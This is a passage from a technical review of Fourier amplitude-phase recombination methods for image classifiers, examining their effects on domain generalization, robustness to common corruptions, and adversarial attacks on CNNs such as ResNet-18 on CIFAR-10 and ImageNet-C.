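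The gains come from emphasizing edges as well as from removing amplitude. Setting the amplitudes to a constant turns a photograph into something like a line drawing. Xu and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.914 between phase-only images and the output of a standard edge detector. If they converted the test images the same way, which their main text doesn't specify, all four domains would have looked more alike.

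Amplitude-only training reduced accuracy in 15 of 16 cases, but these results don't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that amplitude contains hardly any meaningful semantics. When training and test images came from the same domain, accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the original networks' accuracies, but they would need to have been below about 36% for these losses to bring them down to chance, which is about 14% for seven classes.

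Amplitude can be essential outside photography. *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes motion-sensor recordings of two people, with similar phases but different amplitudes. Giving both recordings the same amplitudes removed the periodicity of walking, even though phase had seemed ideal to share between people because it was so similar. This loss is expected because a regular stride concentrates energy in a few frequencies, and the amplitude spectrum shows which ones.

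### Is amplitude style and phase content?

Many papers justify these methods by equating amplitude with style and phase with content. *Test-time Fourier Style Calibration for Domain Generalization* (2022) calls the association natural and applies it to the early layers of a network. *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (2025) supports it with formulas that express phase as a ratio of contrasts and amplitude as the strength of a frequency. The formulas are correct, but they can't show whether amplitude or phase identifies an object.

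Amplitude does capture some kinds of style. Brightening a whole picture evenly multiplies every amplitude by the same factor and leaves the phases alone, and a colour cast mostly changes the balance of amplitudes between the colour channels. Yang and Soatto had this kind of variation in mind when they argued that the sensor or the lighting shouldn't affect whether something is a vehicle.

Amplitude doesn't capture styles that consist of local structure. A pencil sketch has thin dark lines on white paper, and lines, like edges, depend on phase, so giving a photograph the amplitudes of a sketch doesn't produce a sketch. Amplitude spectra also contain some content, such as the bars of a picket fence.

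Style transfer offers some support for the equation, but inside a network rather than in the image. *Style Spectroscope* (2022) connects the Gram matrix, the usual measure of texture, with the amplitudes of a network's feature maps, and connects the content loss, which measures changes in spatial arrangement, with their phases. For two feature maps of N × N values with amplitudes A and B and phases φ and ψ, the content loss is proportional to

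$$\sum_{u,v}\left[A^2+B^2-2AB\cos(\varphi-\psi)\right].$$

If the amplitudes are fixed, the loss is smallest when the phases match. For the outputs of two filters i and j, the Gram matrix entry is

$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}A_iA_j\cos(\varphi_i-\varphi_j).$$

When i = j, the cosine is 1 and the entry depends only on amplitude. The other entries also depend on the phase differences between filters, so even this measure of style doesn't depend on amplitude alone.

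Papers also disagree about which frequencies matter. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) attributes FDA's success to low-frequency components that capture essential structure. Yang and Soatto replaced the low-frequency amplitudes for nearly the opposite reason, because these amplitudes can vary a great deal without affecting what people see in the image.

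*Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (2023) sometimes mixes phase and sometimes amplitude, depending on the labels and domains of the two images. This allows for the possibility that both contain useful information.

### What newer methods change

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the assumption but change where the new amplitudes come from, how often they swap amplitudes, or the task. *SemAlign* (2026), a method for training with few labels, stores amplitudes from earlier images and swaps them into later ones, so the new amplitudes needn't come from the current batch. It also trains on images with constant amplitude.

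*FOUND* (2025) applies Xu and colleagues' interpolation to object detection, where a network must draw a box around each object. It alters each image only with a certain probability, so that the network also trains on unaltered images and doesn't overfit to the augmentation's artefacts. This may make training more stable, but it also preserves part of the link between amplitude and class.

The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes another detection method, Frequency-based Pseudo-Domain Generation, which mixes amplitudes and keeps the phases so that the boxes stay valid. The objects should stay in place, but strong mixing can create false detail elsewhere, like the bump at the third pixel in the four-pixel example, and the labels don't mark that detail as false.

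*D-GAP* (2025) guides its augmentation with gradients, which measure how sensitive a network's output is to small changes. It alters images in both the frequency domain and the pixels, and relies on phase to preserve the features needed for the task. In *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery*, which goes beyond augmentation, the network has to discover unlabelled categories, and different parts of its internal representation specialise in different frequencies.

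## How much does this training improve accuracy on corrupted images?

Recombining amplitude and phase during training cuts the error rate of small networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by about two thirds. The improvement on ImageNet is smaller, and published scores for the same method differ by almost eight points. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from relying on phase. Recombined images vary in contrast and contain a lot of clutter, so training on them would help with corrupted images even if the networks didn't rely more on phase. Some methods that never separate amplitude from phase also work about as well.

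### Results on CIFAR

Chen and colleagues trained four kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on the corrupted versions of both, without using any of the 15 test corruptions in training. The figures below are average error rates in percent. Mixup, included for comparison, blends two whole images and their labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 55.6 |
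| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| APR-P | 19.7 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2 | 36.8 |
| APR-SP | 10.0 | 33.9 |

Later papers found similar improvements on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18, which was not among the four networks. *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation* (Lee, Lee and Myung, 2023) reports that APR-SP lowered its error from 25.3% to 8.7%, and *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) reports a drop from 25.4% to 9.1%.

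APR-SP also helps networks detect unfamiliar images. In a test that used a ResNet-18's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from those of six other test sets, APR-SP raised the mean AUROC from 88.1% to 94.7%. AUROC here is the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

On CIFAR-10-C, APR-S alone lowers the error by 16.8 points, and adding APR-P lowers it by another 2.2. APR-S's larger effect fits poorly with the theory behind the method, because training with it still leaves amplitude predictive of the class.

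### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues used APR-SP to lower a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 65.0, while its error on clean images rose from 23.9% to 24.4%. AugMix had an mCE of 68.4 and a clean error of only 22.4%. The researchers also combined APR-SP with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. The combination had an mCE of 57.5 and a clean error of 26.4%. DeepAugment by itself had an mCE of 63.1 and a clean error of 26.3%, so it accounts for nearly all of the combination's extra clean error.

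mCE is hard to read as accuracy because it is measured relative to AlexNet. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) reports both measures for many networks. Networks with an mCE close to 80.6 classified about 36% of corrupted images correctly, and a network with an mCE of 64.9 classified 49% correctly. If Chen and colleagues' networks follow the same relation, APR-SP raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 13 percentage points, to about 49%, which is well below the 76% it reached on clean images.

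Later papers give APR-SP worse scores. Lee and colleagues report an mCE of 67.4 and Yucel and colleagues report 68.9, both with a clean error of 24.4%. Both teams used released weights where they could, so they may have tested the same network but prepared the corrupted images differently. Vaish and colleagues report 72.7, but their APR-SP network had a clean error of 28.1%, which suggests a less successful training run.

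The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. The first three papers list the same 80.6 for ordinary training, with identical scores for every corruption, so they probably share one measurement. Vaish and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with a similar clean error. Compared with each paper's own baseline, the improvement from APR-SP ranges from 4.0 to 15.6 points.

Vaish and colleagues also tested APR-SP on two other sets of corruptions. It lowered the mCE from 79.4 to 72.5 on ImageNet-C̄, which has ten corruptions that aren't in ImageNet-C, but raised it from 76.1 to 78.4 on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take account of the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The network's poor clean accuracy may explain some of that increase, but the result suggests that ImageNet-C isn't a reliable measure of robustness in general.

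### Which corruptions benefit?

Chen and colleagues think APR-SP helps because common corruptions change amplitude and leave phase mostly intact. If so, it should help most with corruptions that change only amplitude, and least with those that change phase. Their scores for individual corruptions allow a rough test. The table below gives these scores as errors relative to AlexNet's, in percent, sorted by improvement. The descriptions of the spectra, and the comparison based on them, are this report's analysis of the published scores, not results from the paper.

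| Corruption | Main effect | Ordinary | APR-SP | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | Alters both spectra, mostly in weak waves | 82 | 54 | 28 |
| Fog | Lowers contrast and adds a smooth haze | 75 | 49 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise | Alters both spectra, mostly in weak waves | 79 | 55 | 24 |
| Snow | Adds flakes with their own edges | 86 | 62 | 24 |
| Contrast | Shrinks amplitudes and keeps phases | 79 | 57 | 22 |
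| Shot noise | Alters both spectra, mostly in weak waves | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| Frost | Adds ice patterns with their own edges | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| Motion blur | Mainly weakens waves that vary along the motion | 84 | 68 | 16 |
| Defocus blur | Weakens fine waves and keeps most phases | 82 | 68 | 14 |
| Brightness | Mainly changes the average brightness | 65 | 53 | 12 |
| JPEG | Rounds off fine detail in small blocks | 80 | 69 | 11 |
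| Elastic | Moves parts of the image | 91 | 83 | 8 |
| Pixelation | Merges neighbouring pixels | 77 | 70 | 7 |
| Glass blur | Moves pixels short distances | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Zoom blur | Averages enlarged copies | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Parts of this pattern fit the explanation. Reducing contrast doesn't change an image's phases, and APR-SP improves accuracy on low-contrast images a lot. The four smallest improvements are for corruptions that move or merge details, which changes the phases.

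Accuracy improved more on noise than on the corruptions that come closest to changing only amplitude, even though noise also alters phases. The average gain was 24 points for the three kinds of noise and 16 points for contrast, brightness and defocus blur. The average for all 15 corruptions was also about 16 points. Accuracy on snow and frost improved a lot too, although they cover the image with new edges.

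Some mismatches may not count against the explanation. When blur almost erases a wave, little phase information is left to use. Brightness changes were already the easiest corruption, so there was less to gain. The arcsin bound from the first section shows that noise can barely shift the phases of strong waves, so a network that relied on those phases could tolerate it. But this claim about strong waves is narrower than the one Chen and colleagues make. Lee and colleagues applied each corruption to one ImageNet-C image at middle severity and found that, on average, most phases shifted by at least a moderate amount. Their count exaggerates the damage to what a viewer sees because it treats weak and strong waves alike, but it still contradicts the idea that corruptions leave phase unchanged.

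The separate scores for APR-P and APR-S match the explanation somewhat better. APR-P improved contrast by 21 points, fog by 20 and noise by an average of 14, compared with 9, 13 and 19 for APR-S. So the version that makes amplitude uninformative does work better on contrast. But APR-P also improved pixelation by 11 points, while APR-S made it slightly worse, and AugMix, which doesn't swap amplitudes, lowered the contrast score to 58, the same as APR-P. The fog result is more distinctive, because AugMix reached only 67 there, compared with 49 for APR-SP. AugMix was much better on zoom blur, with 66 against 80.

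### Does relying on phase cause the improvement?

An APR-P image has exactly the overall contrast of the image that supplied its amplitudes, at least before clipping, so training on such images also exposes the network to varied contrast. It exposes the network to clutter too. If both images have the same average spectrum and their amplitudes vary around it independently, as in Gaussian noise, then the swapped image's correlation with its phase donor, leaving out average brightness, is about 0.79, as in the earlier calculation with random complex numbers. The swapped image amounts to a copy of the phase donor at 79% of its contrast, plus misplaced detail that holds the other 38% of the energy. Real photographs will differ, but a network that learns to classify images despite this much clutter should get better at handling noise, snow and frost, whether it relies on amplitude or phase.

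Ordinary noise would not have the same effect. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adding Gaussian noise to training images improved networks' accuracy on all kinds of noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on fog and contrast. Its explanation is that Gaussian noise has far more energy in fine waves than natural images do, so the training protects against fine disturbances at the expense of coarse ones. APR-P improves accuracy on both fog and contrast. The clutter from swapping has a spectrum like a photograph's, with most of its energy in coarse waves, so it may teach a network to cope with coarse disturbances such as fog. Together with the varied contrast, this could explain APR-P's results even if the network had not relied on amplitude to identify classes.

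APR-S's gains are also hard to credit to amplitude swapping alone, because the varied image operations it shares with AugMix improve robustness by themselves. The two methods perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10-C (12.2% and 12.5%), and AugMix is better on ImageNet-C. But AugMix isn't a clean control, because it also mixes several altered copies of an image and adds a loss that rewards consistent predictions. A clean control would be to train on the same altered images without swapping their amplitudes.

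A method called HybridAugment comes closer to a control for the amplitude swap. Yucel and colleagues replace the fine detail of one image with that of another, amplitudes and phases together:

$$\tilde x=\text{blur}(x)+\left[x'-\text{blur}(x')\right].$$

HybridAugment combines the coarse part of one image with the fine detail of another, and keeps the label of the image that supplies the coarse part. It also has a single-image version, which uses operations like those in APR-S. Averaged over five CNNs, the two versions together had an error of 10.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 9.8% for APR-SP and 28.3% for ordinary training. Using only pairs of images, HybridAugment was slightly better than APR-P, with an error of 18.3% against 19.1%. So on small images, a network can get nearly all of the benefit without any training that favours phase over amplitude. The amplitude swap had a clearer advantage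 on ImageNet-C, where APR-SP had a mean corruption error of 68.9 and HybridAugment 71.2.

The best evidence for the importance of phase comes from the two-output experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which more weight on the phase label raised accuracy, especially on corrupted images. For a swapped image with phase label y and amplitude label y′, the training loss was

$$\lambda\,\ell(f_P,y)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_A,y'),$$

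where ℓ is the usual classification loss, f_P and f_A are the outputs for the phase donor's and the amplitude donor's class, and λ is the weight on the phase label. The network's final answer came from the same weighted combination, λf_P + (1 − λ)f_A. Increasing λ also made the network better at detecting unfamiliar images.

This design holds the images constant, so contrast changes and clutter can't explain the differences between values of λ. But a low λ makes the task harder, because amplitude contains less information about the class, and a network that can't classify intact photographs well will do badly on corrupted ones too. Accuracy rises more on corrupted images than on intact ones, which suggests that the harder task isn't the only cause. But the experiment compares different labels for swapped images, whereas the improvement in question is over ordinary training. It shows that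 the phase label is the right one to use, but not how much of the improvement depends on phase.

A more direct test would measure networks' phase-following rates before and after several kinds of augmentation, including HybridAugment and AugMix. If reliance on phase causes the gains in accuracy, the networks whose rates rise most should also improve most on corrupted images.

### Methods that alter phase as well

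Training with fixed phases may leave a network unprepared for corruptions that change phases. Lee and colleagues therefore alter both amplitudes and phases. Their method, vital phase augmentation (VIPAug), replaces the amplitudes as APR-SP does, then finds the strongest wave in each 2 × 2 block of the spectrum. The researchers call the phases of these waves "vital", and VIPAug changes them little or not at all. It adds small random angles to the other phases, and in some training steps it replaces them with the phases of fractal images, which belong to no class.

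Lee and colleagues protect the strong waves because they believe that these contain more of the object's features. The arcsin bound provides another reason.

VIPAug lowered CIFAR-10-C error to 8.4%, from 8.7% with APR-SP. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, it scored 65.8. The VIPAug paper lists 67.4 for APR-SP, but Chen and colleagues reported 65.0. Accuracy improved mainly on images with noise, snow and frost, as we would expect if training with altered phases helps. It got slightly worse on images with contrast changes and JPEG compression.

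VIPAug scored 63.2 on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, where lower scores are better. When Lee and colleagues reversed the method, protecting a weaker wave in each block and altering the strongest one, the score rose to 68.2, worse than APR-SP's 65.4. This supports the distinction between strong and weak waves and is some evidence that networks trained this way use the phases of strong waves.

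VIPAug's advantage over APR-SP may not come from altering the other phases. The random angles are tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.014 radians (less than 1°) for CIFAR-10 and even less for ImageNet. VIPAug also uses a three-dimensional Fourier transform that combines the colour channels. Switching to the usual two-dimensional transform raised its error on CIFAR-100-C by 2.3 percentage points. That would put it at about 33.5%, above APR-SP's 31.5%, so the whole advantage on that dataset may depend on how VIPAug treats colour.

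HybridAugment++ combines the two ideas that Yucel and colleagues compared. It gives the coarse part of an image new amplitudes, then adds fine detail from a third image. Averaged over the five CNNs, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 8.9%, compared with 9.8% for APR-SP. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, it scored 67.3 and APR-SP scored 68.9. Its clean error was 23.7%, slightly better than with ordinary training. A stronger blur, which replaces more of the fine detail, improved the ImageNet-C score to 65.8 but raised the clean error to 25.5%. It also made results worse on ImageNet-C̄, probably because that benchmark's corruptions affect other frequencies. Some of the apparent general robustness on ImageNet-C may therefore come from matching the frequencies that ImageNet-C disturbs.

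Vaish and colleagues don't swap anything. Their Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) adds one random wave to each colour channel of a training image:

$$\tilde x_c=\text{clip}(x_c+\sigma_c W_c).$$

W_c is a wave of random frequency and direction, and σ_c is its random strength, usually small but sometimes large. Adding the wave changes both the amplitude and the phase of the coefficients at its frequency, so AFA doesn't specifically train the network to rely on one more than the other. AFA lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised its clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5%. In the same comparison, APR-SP had an mCE of 72.7, or 66.7 with AFA added. The best ResNet-50 had an mCE of 59.2 and was trained with both AFA and PRIME, which applies random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours.

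AFA's result depends on more than the added waves, because the network also keeps separate normalisation statistics for altered images. When Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without these separate statistics or the accompanying loss term, its mCE on ImageNet-C was 84.4, only slightly better than the 84.7 of ordinary training. With both, it was 81.0. The comparison with APR-SP shows that a large improvement doesn't require preserving phase, but it doesn't prove that adding waves is better than swapping amplitudes, because APR-SP might also benefit from such a change.

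### Does large-scale pretraining make these methods redundant?

Large pretrained models now score far better on ImageNet-C than any of the networks above. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabeled images. Its developers froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on ordinary ImageNet images. With this classifier, the model scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and classified 88.4% of clean images correctly. Whether 19.6 is an mCE or a plain error rate, it is far below the 57.5 that Chen and colleagues reached with DeepAugment.

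Size alone doesn't explain such scores. EVA-CLIP, which has 18 billion parameters, scored 33.0 in the same comparison. SigLIP 2 was more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, at 89.1%, but scored 30.0 on corrupted ones.

These scores also mean something different from a ResNet-50's because, as *LAION-C* points out, pictures from the web already include noise, blur, fog and JPEG artefacts. A model trained on them may have seen the test corruptions in training, whereas a network trained only on ImageNet has to generalise to corruptions it has hardly seen. *LAION-C* compared image features and found that ImageNet-C is considerably closer to a large web collection than the paper's own artificial distortions are. Training on such images still helps anyone who needs a classifier that works in fog, but the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model relies on phase.

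Some pretrained models still do poorly on corrupted images. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% for brightness and 13–14% for the three kinds of noise. Work on test-time adaptation often uses only the highest severity, so this average shouldn't be compared with averages over all five severities. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise and shot noise were the only corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across several models. APR-SP brought some of its largest improvements on noise, so fine-tuning a model like CLIP on swapped images would be worth trying.

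Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tested a pretrained ViT-B/32 that classified 53.5% of ImageNet-C images correctly. After further fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, a small set of difficult photographs, one version classified only 47.5% of the ImageNet-C images correctly. Vaish and colleagues' ResNet-50 with PRIME and AFA reached 53.9% after training on ImageNet alone, so a good augmentation can help a small network as much as pretraining helped this transformer.

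Researchers are still developing training methods for smaller networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, tests a new method on corrupted ImageNet-100 images and on corrupted images for object detection and segmentation. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) builds on the observation that fine-tuning a large pretrained model can give substantially more robustness than training from scratch. Someone who can run such a model will probably gain more from choosing a good one than from swapping amplitudes.

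It is not yet known whether swapping would further improve a large pretrained model. The nearest evidence comes from Yucel and colleagues, who trained Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with and without HybridAugment++. The method lowered its mCE from 59.5 to 54.8 and its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%. Swin-Tiny started with a much better mCE than a ResNet-50, and its improvement of 4.7 points was less than half the 13.3 points that the ResNet-50 gained from the same method.

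## Does shifting reliance towards phase protect against adversarial attack?

Training a network to rely more on phase gives it almost no protection against adversarial attack. Adding spectral recombination to adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, raises accuracy under attack by a few percentage points at most. An attacker can change phases as well as amplitudes, and computes the perturbation for a specific network, whereas fog does not depend on the network.

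### Three attacks

FGSM changes an image in a single step, and PGD takes many smaller steps within the same limit on the total change. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth, Square, tries random changes without using the network's gradients.

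The choice of attack affects accuracy considerably. In *DAT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-18 trained on PGD images. Its accuracy was 56.9% against FGSM, 51.3% against 20 steps of PGD and 47.6% against AutoAttack. Unless stated otherwise, all results in this section are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Recombination without adversarial training

Chen and colleagues list adversarial attack among the problems that APR helps with, but they never attack a network trained with APR alone. Tan and colleagues attacked such networks with 20 steps of PGD. Their ResNet-18 classified 0.3% of images correctly when trained with APR-SP, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training. A WideResNet scored 0.3% with APR-SP and 0.2% without it, and a DenseNet scored 0.0% either way. On CIFAR-100, all these networks scored 0.0%.

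APR-SP helps slightly against weaker attacks, but a standard attack still succeeds almost every time. One version of PGD limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 0.5, whereas changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 would give a length of 1.74. Against this version, APR-SP raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 1.1% to 7.7%. Against FGSM with a large budget of 32/255, it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 54.3%.

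This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance on amplitude explains adversarial vulnerability. The same training helps considerably with common corruptions, so it does change what the network learns. APR-SP may not have shifted the network's reliance far enough, and Tan and colleagues didn't measure phase-following rates before and after training. But anyone defending the idea on those grounds would have to explain why a shift large enough to help with fog and noise barely helps against PGD.

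### Adding recombination to adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\right),$$

where ℓ is the network's loss, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. PGD usually takes ten steps per image, each of which requires a gradient, so researchers have tried to save time by using FGSM instead.

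Chen and colleagues added APR to this faster method, recombining the images before attacking them. They tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack. For comparison, they included Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| FGSM with Cutout | 81.3% | 41.6% |
| FGSM with APR-P | 85.3% | 44.1% |
| FGSM with APR-S | 83.5% | 45.0% |
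| FGSM with APR-SP | 84.3% | 45.7% |

APR-SP raises accuracy under attack by 2.5 percentage points without lowering it on clean images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each score is about half a point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to which images were in the test set. The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

As with corruptions, APR-S helps more than APR-P, perhaps because its images are more varied. Chen and colleagues' appendix would suggest the opposite. There, they attribute the adversarial gains to APR-P because it makes networks more tolerant of disturbances at low and intermediate frequencies.

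Tan and colleagues tried the same combination on a WideResNet and judged it worse than their own methods. On CIFAR-10, APR raised accuracy under PGD from 19.1% to 36.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 83.2%. Two of their methods reached 40.4% and 40.8% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, however, APR had the highest PGD accuracy of all, at 16.8%, compared with 14.3% and 15.9% for those two methods. APR's gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the one Chen and colleagues found, mainly because the baseline had gone wrong.

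### Catastrophic overfitting

Tan and colleagues' baseline network, trained only on FGSM images, correctly classified 88.6% of FGSM images but only 86.8% of clean images and 19.1% of PGD images. The gaps were wider on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 83.2% on FGSM images, 64.3% on clean images and 0.7% on PGD images. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes very good at the attack it was trained on but stays weak against others.

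One likely reason the attack makes images easier to classify is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to identify the label from the added pattern. Training can also make FGSM ineffective without making the network robust. FGSM measures the slope of the loss only at the original image, so its single large step fails if training bends the loss enough to make that slope misleading. PGD measures the slope again after every step, so it can still find a perturbation that fools the network.

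A change to the training images that prevents this failure can therefore raise PGD accuracy greatly, even if it has nothing to do with phase. To judge a new method, we need to know whether the baseline had overfitted.

PGD training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through training.

### Swapping spectra with an attacked copy

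APR takes its new amplitudes from another picture or another view of the same one. Tan and colleagues' method, the adversarial amplitude swap, takes them from an attacked copy of the same picture:

1. Attack the clean image x, using the network's current weights, to get x_adv.
2. Fourier-transform both images and separate their amplitudes from their phases.
3. Combine the attacked image's amplitudes with the clean image's phases to make an adversarial amplitude image.
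4. Combine the clean image's amplitudes with the attacked image's phases to make an adversarial phase image.
5. Train on clean images and one of the two new kinds, keeping the original labels.

With A for amplitude and φ for phase, the two new images are

$$x_{AA}=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[A_{x_{adv}}\,e^{i\varphi_x}\right],\qquad x_{AP}=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[A_x\,e^{i\varphi_{x_{adv}}}\right].$$

(The sentence before these equations in the paper lists the two combinations in the wrong order, but the equations match the names and the rest of the text.)

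Tan and colleagues made the attacked images with FGSM, then tested three networks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, in percent.

| Training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 / 0.0 | 94.1 / 0.2 | 93.4 / 0.0 |
| APR-SP | 94.6 / 0.3 | 94.3 / 0.3 | 93.7 / 0.0 |
| Clean and FGSM | 93.3 / 3.4 | 86.1 / 45.7 | 87.4 / 31.6 |
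| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 92.8 / 30.6 | 91.3 / 28.7 | 91.9 / 22.1 |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 89.1 / 33.5 | 88.3 / 38.4 | 88.8 / 25.4 |

The two swaps beat ordinary adversarial training in only two of six comparisons, the two where the baseline had overfitted. One was for the ResNet-18, where both swaps did far better than the baseline, which scored 87.4% against FGSM but 3.4% against PGD. The baselines for the other two networks hadn't overfitted, and they beat both swaps. On CIFAR-100, only the WideResNet baseline overfitted, and this was again the only network for which the swaps did better under PGD (8.9% and 13.3%, against 1.3%).

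Tan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with PGD images in training, which prevented catastrophic overfitting. Ordinary adversarial training then had the highest PGD accuracy for all three networks on both datasets. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 53.9%, compared with 47.9% for adversarial amplitude and 44.0% for adversarial phase. Adversarial amplitude had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, 90.1% against 85.0%, and helped more with corruptions. Adversarial training with weaker perturbations might give a similar compromise, but Tan and colleagues didn't compare it with the swap.

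There is good reason to think that the swap does weaken the perturbation. Suppose an attack moves a Fourier coefficient from F to F′. The adversarial amplitude image changes that coefficient only by the difference in amplitude, and

$$\big|\,|F'|-|F|\,\big|\le|F'-F|.$$

The total length of the change therefore can't exceed that of the original attack. When the attack adds little compared with a wave's amplitude, its addition splits into a part that changes the coefficient's length and a part at right angles that turns it. If the addition points in a random direction, each part has half the energy on average. Both kinds of image then contain a weaker version of the attack and have lost much of FGSM's distinctive pattern.

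This would explain why both swaps prevented catastrophic overfitting. Tan and colleagues argue that adversarial amplitude teaches the network to use the clean phases and resist changes in amplitude, and that adversarial phase should likewise teach it to use amplitude. Yet in the table above, adversarial phase gives better PGD accuracy for every network. With PGD images in training, adversarial amplitude did better on two of the three networks for CIFAR-10. If reliance on phase were the main source of the protection, adversarial amplitude should have done better consistently.

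The protection also disappears in harder conditions. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images, the swaps scored 0.5% and 0.6% under PGD, compared with 1.9% for ordinary adversarial training. When Tan and colleagues trained a WideResNet with perturbations of up to half the brightness range, the adversarial amplitude version scored 2.1%, compared with 0.0% for the ordinary version.

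All these scores may be too high, because Tan and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack. Across the defences Li and colleagues tested on a ResNet-18, scores were three to seven points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Tan and colleagues' PGD settings are also unclear. They list a step size of 0.1, over three times the budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). If 0.1 is a fraction of the budget, the attack is normal, but if it is on the brightness scale, every step moves each pixel to one end of its permitted range, and the attack can't reach the values in between.

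### Do attacks work through amplitude or phase?

The swapped images can also be used to test which part of an attack lowers accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested networks trained only on clean images on them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, ran a similar test that included an adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary networks in the first two columns.

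| Image | Tan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 |
| Attacked amplitude, clean phase | 62.2 | 47.8 | 69.0 |
| Attacked phase, clean amplitude | 23.6 | 13.4 | 70.1 |

Restoring the clean phases helped ordinary networks recover much more than restoring the clean amplitudes did. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with four different attacks. They also cite Zhou and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Phase-aware adversarial defense for improving adversarial robustness*, for the view that attacks damage phase severely and amplitude only mildly.

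This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' account. If a network classified images mainly by amplitude, an attacked image should still fool it as long as the image kept its attacked amplitudes. An attack follows the network's gradient, so when most of the damage is in the phases, the network is probably already quite sensitive to phase.

The attacker designed the perturbation as a whole, and the experimenters then kept only the amplitudes. An attacker who knew this in advance could optimise the amplitudes directly, so accuracy against the best amplitude attack would probably be lower than 62.2%.

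After adversarial training, the difference was close to zero and slightly reversed. Li and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained network did better with attacked phases than with attacked amplitudes. They infer that adversarial training teaches networks to use the phase patterns that survive an attack, and that encouraging this further should make them more robust. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if adversarial training simply removed the network's worst weaknesses, which happened to involve phase.

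### Why phase offers no refuge

By the arcsin bound, a small addition can turn a weak wave a long way, but an attacker doesn't need to turn any wave far. In the idealised 32 × 32 image from the first section, a hypothetical network could recognise a class by comparing the phases of 300 fine waves, each with an amplitude of about 4, with the phases typical of that class. Its score is the cosine of the difference between each wave's actual and typical phase, averaged over the 300 waves.

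An unrelated image would typically score within about 0.04 of zero, so a score of 0.10 is good evidence for the class. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the phases of all these waves about 11° away from their typical values. Each shift is small, but together they lower the average by about 0.12, which takes the score slightly below zero.

Random noise of the same size turns some waves towards the typical phase and others away from it, so most of its effect on the score cancels out. A network that uses phase can therefore tolerate noise well and still fail under attack. This may be why APR-SP helps against noise but not against adversarial attacks.

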